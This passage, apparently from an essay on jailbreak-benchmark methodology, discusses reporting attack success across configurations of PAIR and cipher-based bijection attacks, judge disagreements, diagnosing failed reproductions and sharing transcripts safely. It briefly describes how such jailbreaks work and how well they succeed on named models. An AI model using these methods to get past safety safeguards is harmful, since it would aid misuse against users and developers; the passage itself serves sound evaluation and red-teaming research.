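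Getting old code to run can introduce further differences. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% of their code repositories ran without changes. Teams that repair the code in different ways may end up with slightly different tests.

### Reporting several configurations

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that even a perfectly repeatable rate says too little if it covers only one configuration. PAIR comes with three prompt templates, for example, and a tester can choose how many rounds of revision to allow. They want papers to report the rate for every configuration tested, along with two summary measures:

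- The *variant sensitivity measure* is (best rate − mean rate) / best rate. It is zero if all configurations do equally well.
- *Union coverage* is the share of goals that at least one configuration reached.

They tested PAIR on 100 HarmBench goals with its three templates and one, two or three rounds. They also tested 36 configurations of bijection learning, which teaches the target a cipher and then sends the request in code.

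| Attack and target | Best rate | Mean rate | Sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 40% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 52% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 3% | 0.84 | 43% |

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for reporting the results of every configuration, not just the best one, and both seem right. First, a real attacker can try several configurations, and will then reach goals that the best one misses. This answers the objection that only the best rate matters because a real attacker will use the best configuration. Second, researchers have usually run several configurations already, so reporting them all takes little extra work.

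The two summary measures are less convincing. The sensitivity measure depends heavily on which configurations the researchers include. For PAIR on Mistral 7B, it falls from 0.43 to 0.14 if only the three-round tests are counted, so most of it reflects the number of rounds. In the bijection tests, the setting that did best on Mistral 7B uses no cipher, because it leaves all 26 letters unchanged. Keeping only the two mildest of the six cipher levels would lower the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.51.

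Union coverage also mixes differences between configurations with luck, because every extra configuration is another attempt. With one round on Mistral 7B, the three PAIR templates reached 19%, 17% and 24% of goals, and together they reached 48%. If successes had been independent, the expected total would be 49%. Three runs of the best template alone could have reached anywhere from 24% to 56%. Maple and colleagues ran each configuration once, so we can't tell from their data whether the templates find different weaknesses. Repeating a single configuration the same number of times would provide the missing comparison.

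Reporting several configurations also helps preserve continuity in a long series. If a tester uses three attackers from the start and one becomes unavailable, the series for the other two continue without a break.

### Finding out why a result didn't repeat

A failed reproduction can come from a different counting rule, chance, a different model version or different code. Checking them in that order makes sense because a test for chance means little until both rates use the same counting rule, and comparing code usually takes the most work.

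1. Compare the counting rules. Check the goals, the number of attempts, which replies count and the judge. If the original replies exist, score both sets with the same judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how large this effect can be. Over three targets, PAIR's success rate was 91% by a search for refusal phrases, 46% by a trained classifier and 21% by a language-model judge. Translating requests into less common languages scored 96.0% by the phrase search and 2.7% by the language-model judge. Many of the replies simply translated the request back into English.

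2. Check whether chance could explain the remaining difference, allowing for the uncertainty in both results.

3. Check the model versions of the attacker, the target and the judge. A name in the original paper may now lead to another model, so the dates of both tests matter as much as the names.

4. Compare the code. Start with the messages and settings that each program actually sent for a single goal, since a missing instruction or a wrong template often shows up there. Then run both programs on the same goals with the same models.

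Suppose a paper reports a success rate of 60% on 50 goals, and a rerun gets 38%. The paper counted success at any turn, while the rerun judged only the last reply. Rescoring every turn raises the rerun to 48%. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 8 points, so the remaining gap of 12 points is 1.5 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.13. The tester should run more conversations before looking for a fault in the code.

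### The record a study should leave

These checks are possible only if the first team kept the necessary information:

- the exact identifiers of the attacker, target and judges, with any system fingerprints, and for open models the weights, number format, inference software and GPU type;
- the date and time of every conversation;
- all prompts, chat templates, sampling settings and the version of the code;
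- the limits on turns, retries and conversations, and how much of them the attacker used;
- every transcript, including failed and repeated conversations, with each verdict and the judge's full output;
- the number of excluded conversations for each target, with the reasons;
- the number of conversations and successes for each goal;
- the success rates with their intervals, and whether these cover only the tested goals or all goals of that kind.

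The counts per goal are especially valuable for data that fit in one small table. Another researcher can use them to calculate any of the three success rates up to the number of conversations held, estimate the within-goal variance, and pair the results with a rerun. The counts give an attacker very little help.

### Sharing transcripts without helping attackers

Transcripts are the hardest part of the record to publish because they may contain harmful answers from the target, and the attacker's messages might work on other models. If the answers are removed, readers can't check the judge's verdicts. Removing the attacker's messages prevents replay and makes it hard to see whether the attacker refused or drifted from its goal.

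*JailbreakBench* released its prompts and results openly after sharing them with leading AI companies. The paper argued that most attack code was already public, that search engines could find most of the same information, and that developers could use the prompts to train safer models. These arguments were reasonable for 100 fixed requests and the models of 2024. The argument about search engines gets weaker as models become able to give help that a web search can't.

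*Jailbreak Foundry* acknowledges that making attacks easier to rebuild could also make them easier to misuse. Its slides say that the project doesn't publish "operational attack recipes", though its code for turning papers into working attacks is public. Many other projects seem to have given the risk of misuse less thought, since only 6% of the repositories in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* included any ethical considerations.

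Controlled access is a plausible compromise. The researchers publish the settings, counts, verdicts and exclusions, and an independent body keeps the transcripts for people with a legitimate reason to read them. The researchers can also publish a *cryptographic hash* of each transcript file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that later readers can confirm they have the originals.

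The host would need to outlast the study, apply its rules fairly and answer requests quickly enough for researchers to use the data. It also shouldn't be the developer of the tested model, because the developer would have an interest in who gets to check the results. Government institutes are possible hosts. Staff from the British and US institutes have already written a paper with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about a large public competition to attack AI agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

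Researchers can also include some harmless goals, such as the library's code words, and publish those transcripts in full. Outsiders could then check the program, the judge and the attacker's behaviour on real conversations. Someone might still reuse the attacker's messages for worse purposes, so researchers need to review even these transcripts before releasing them.
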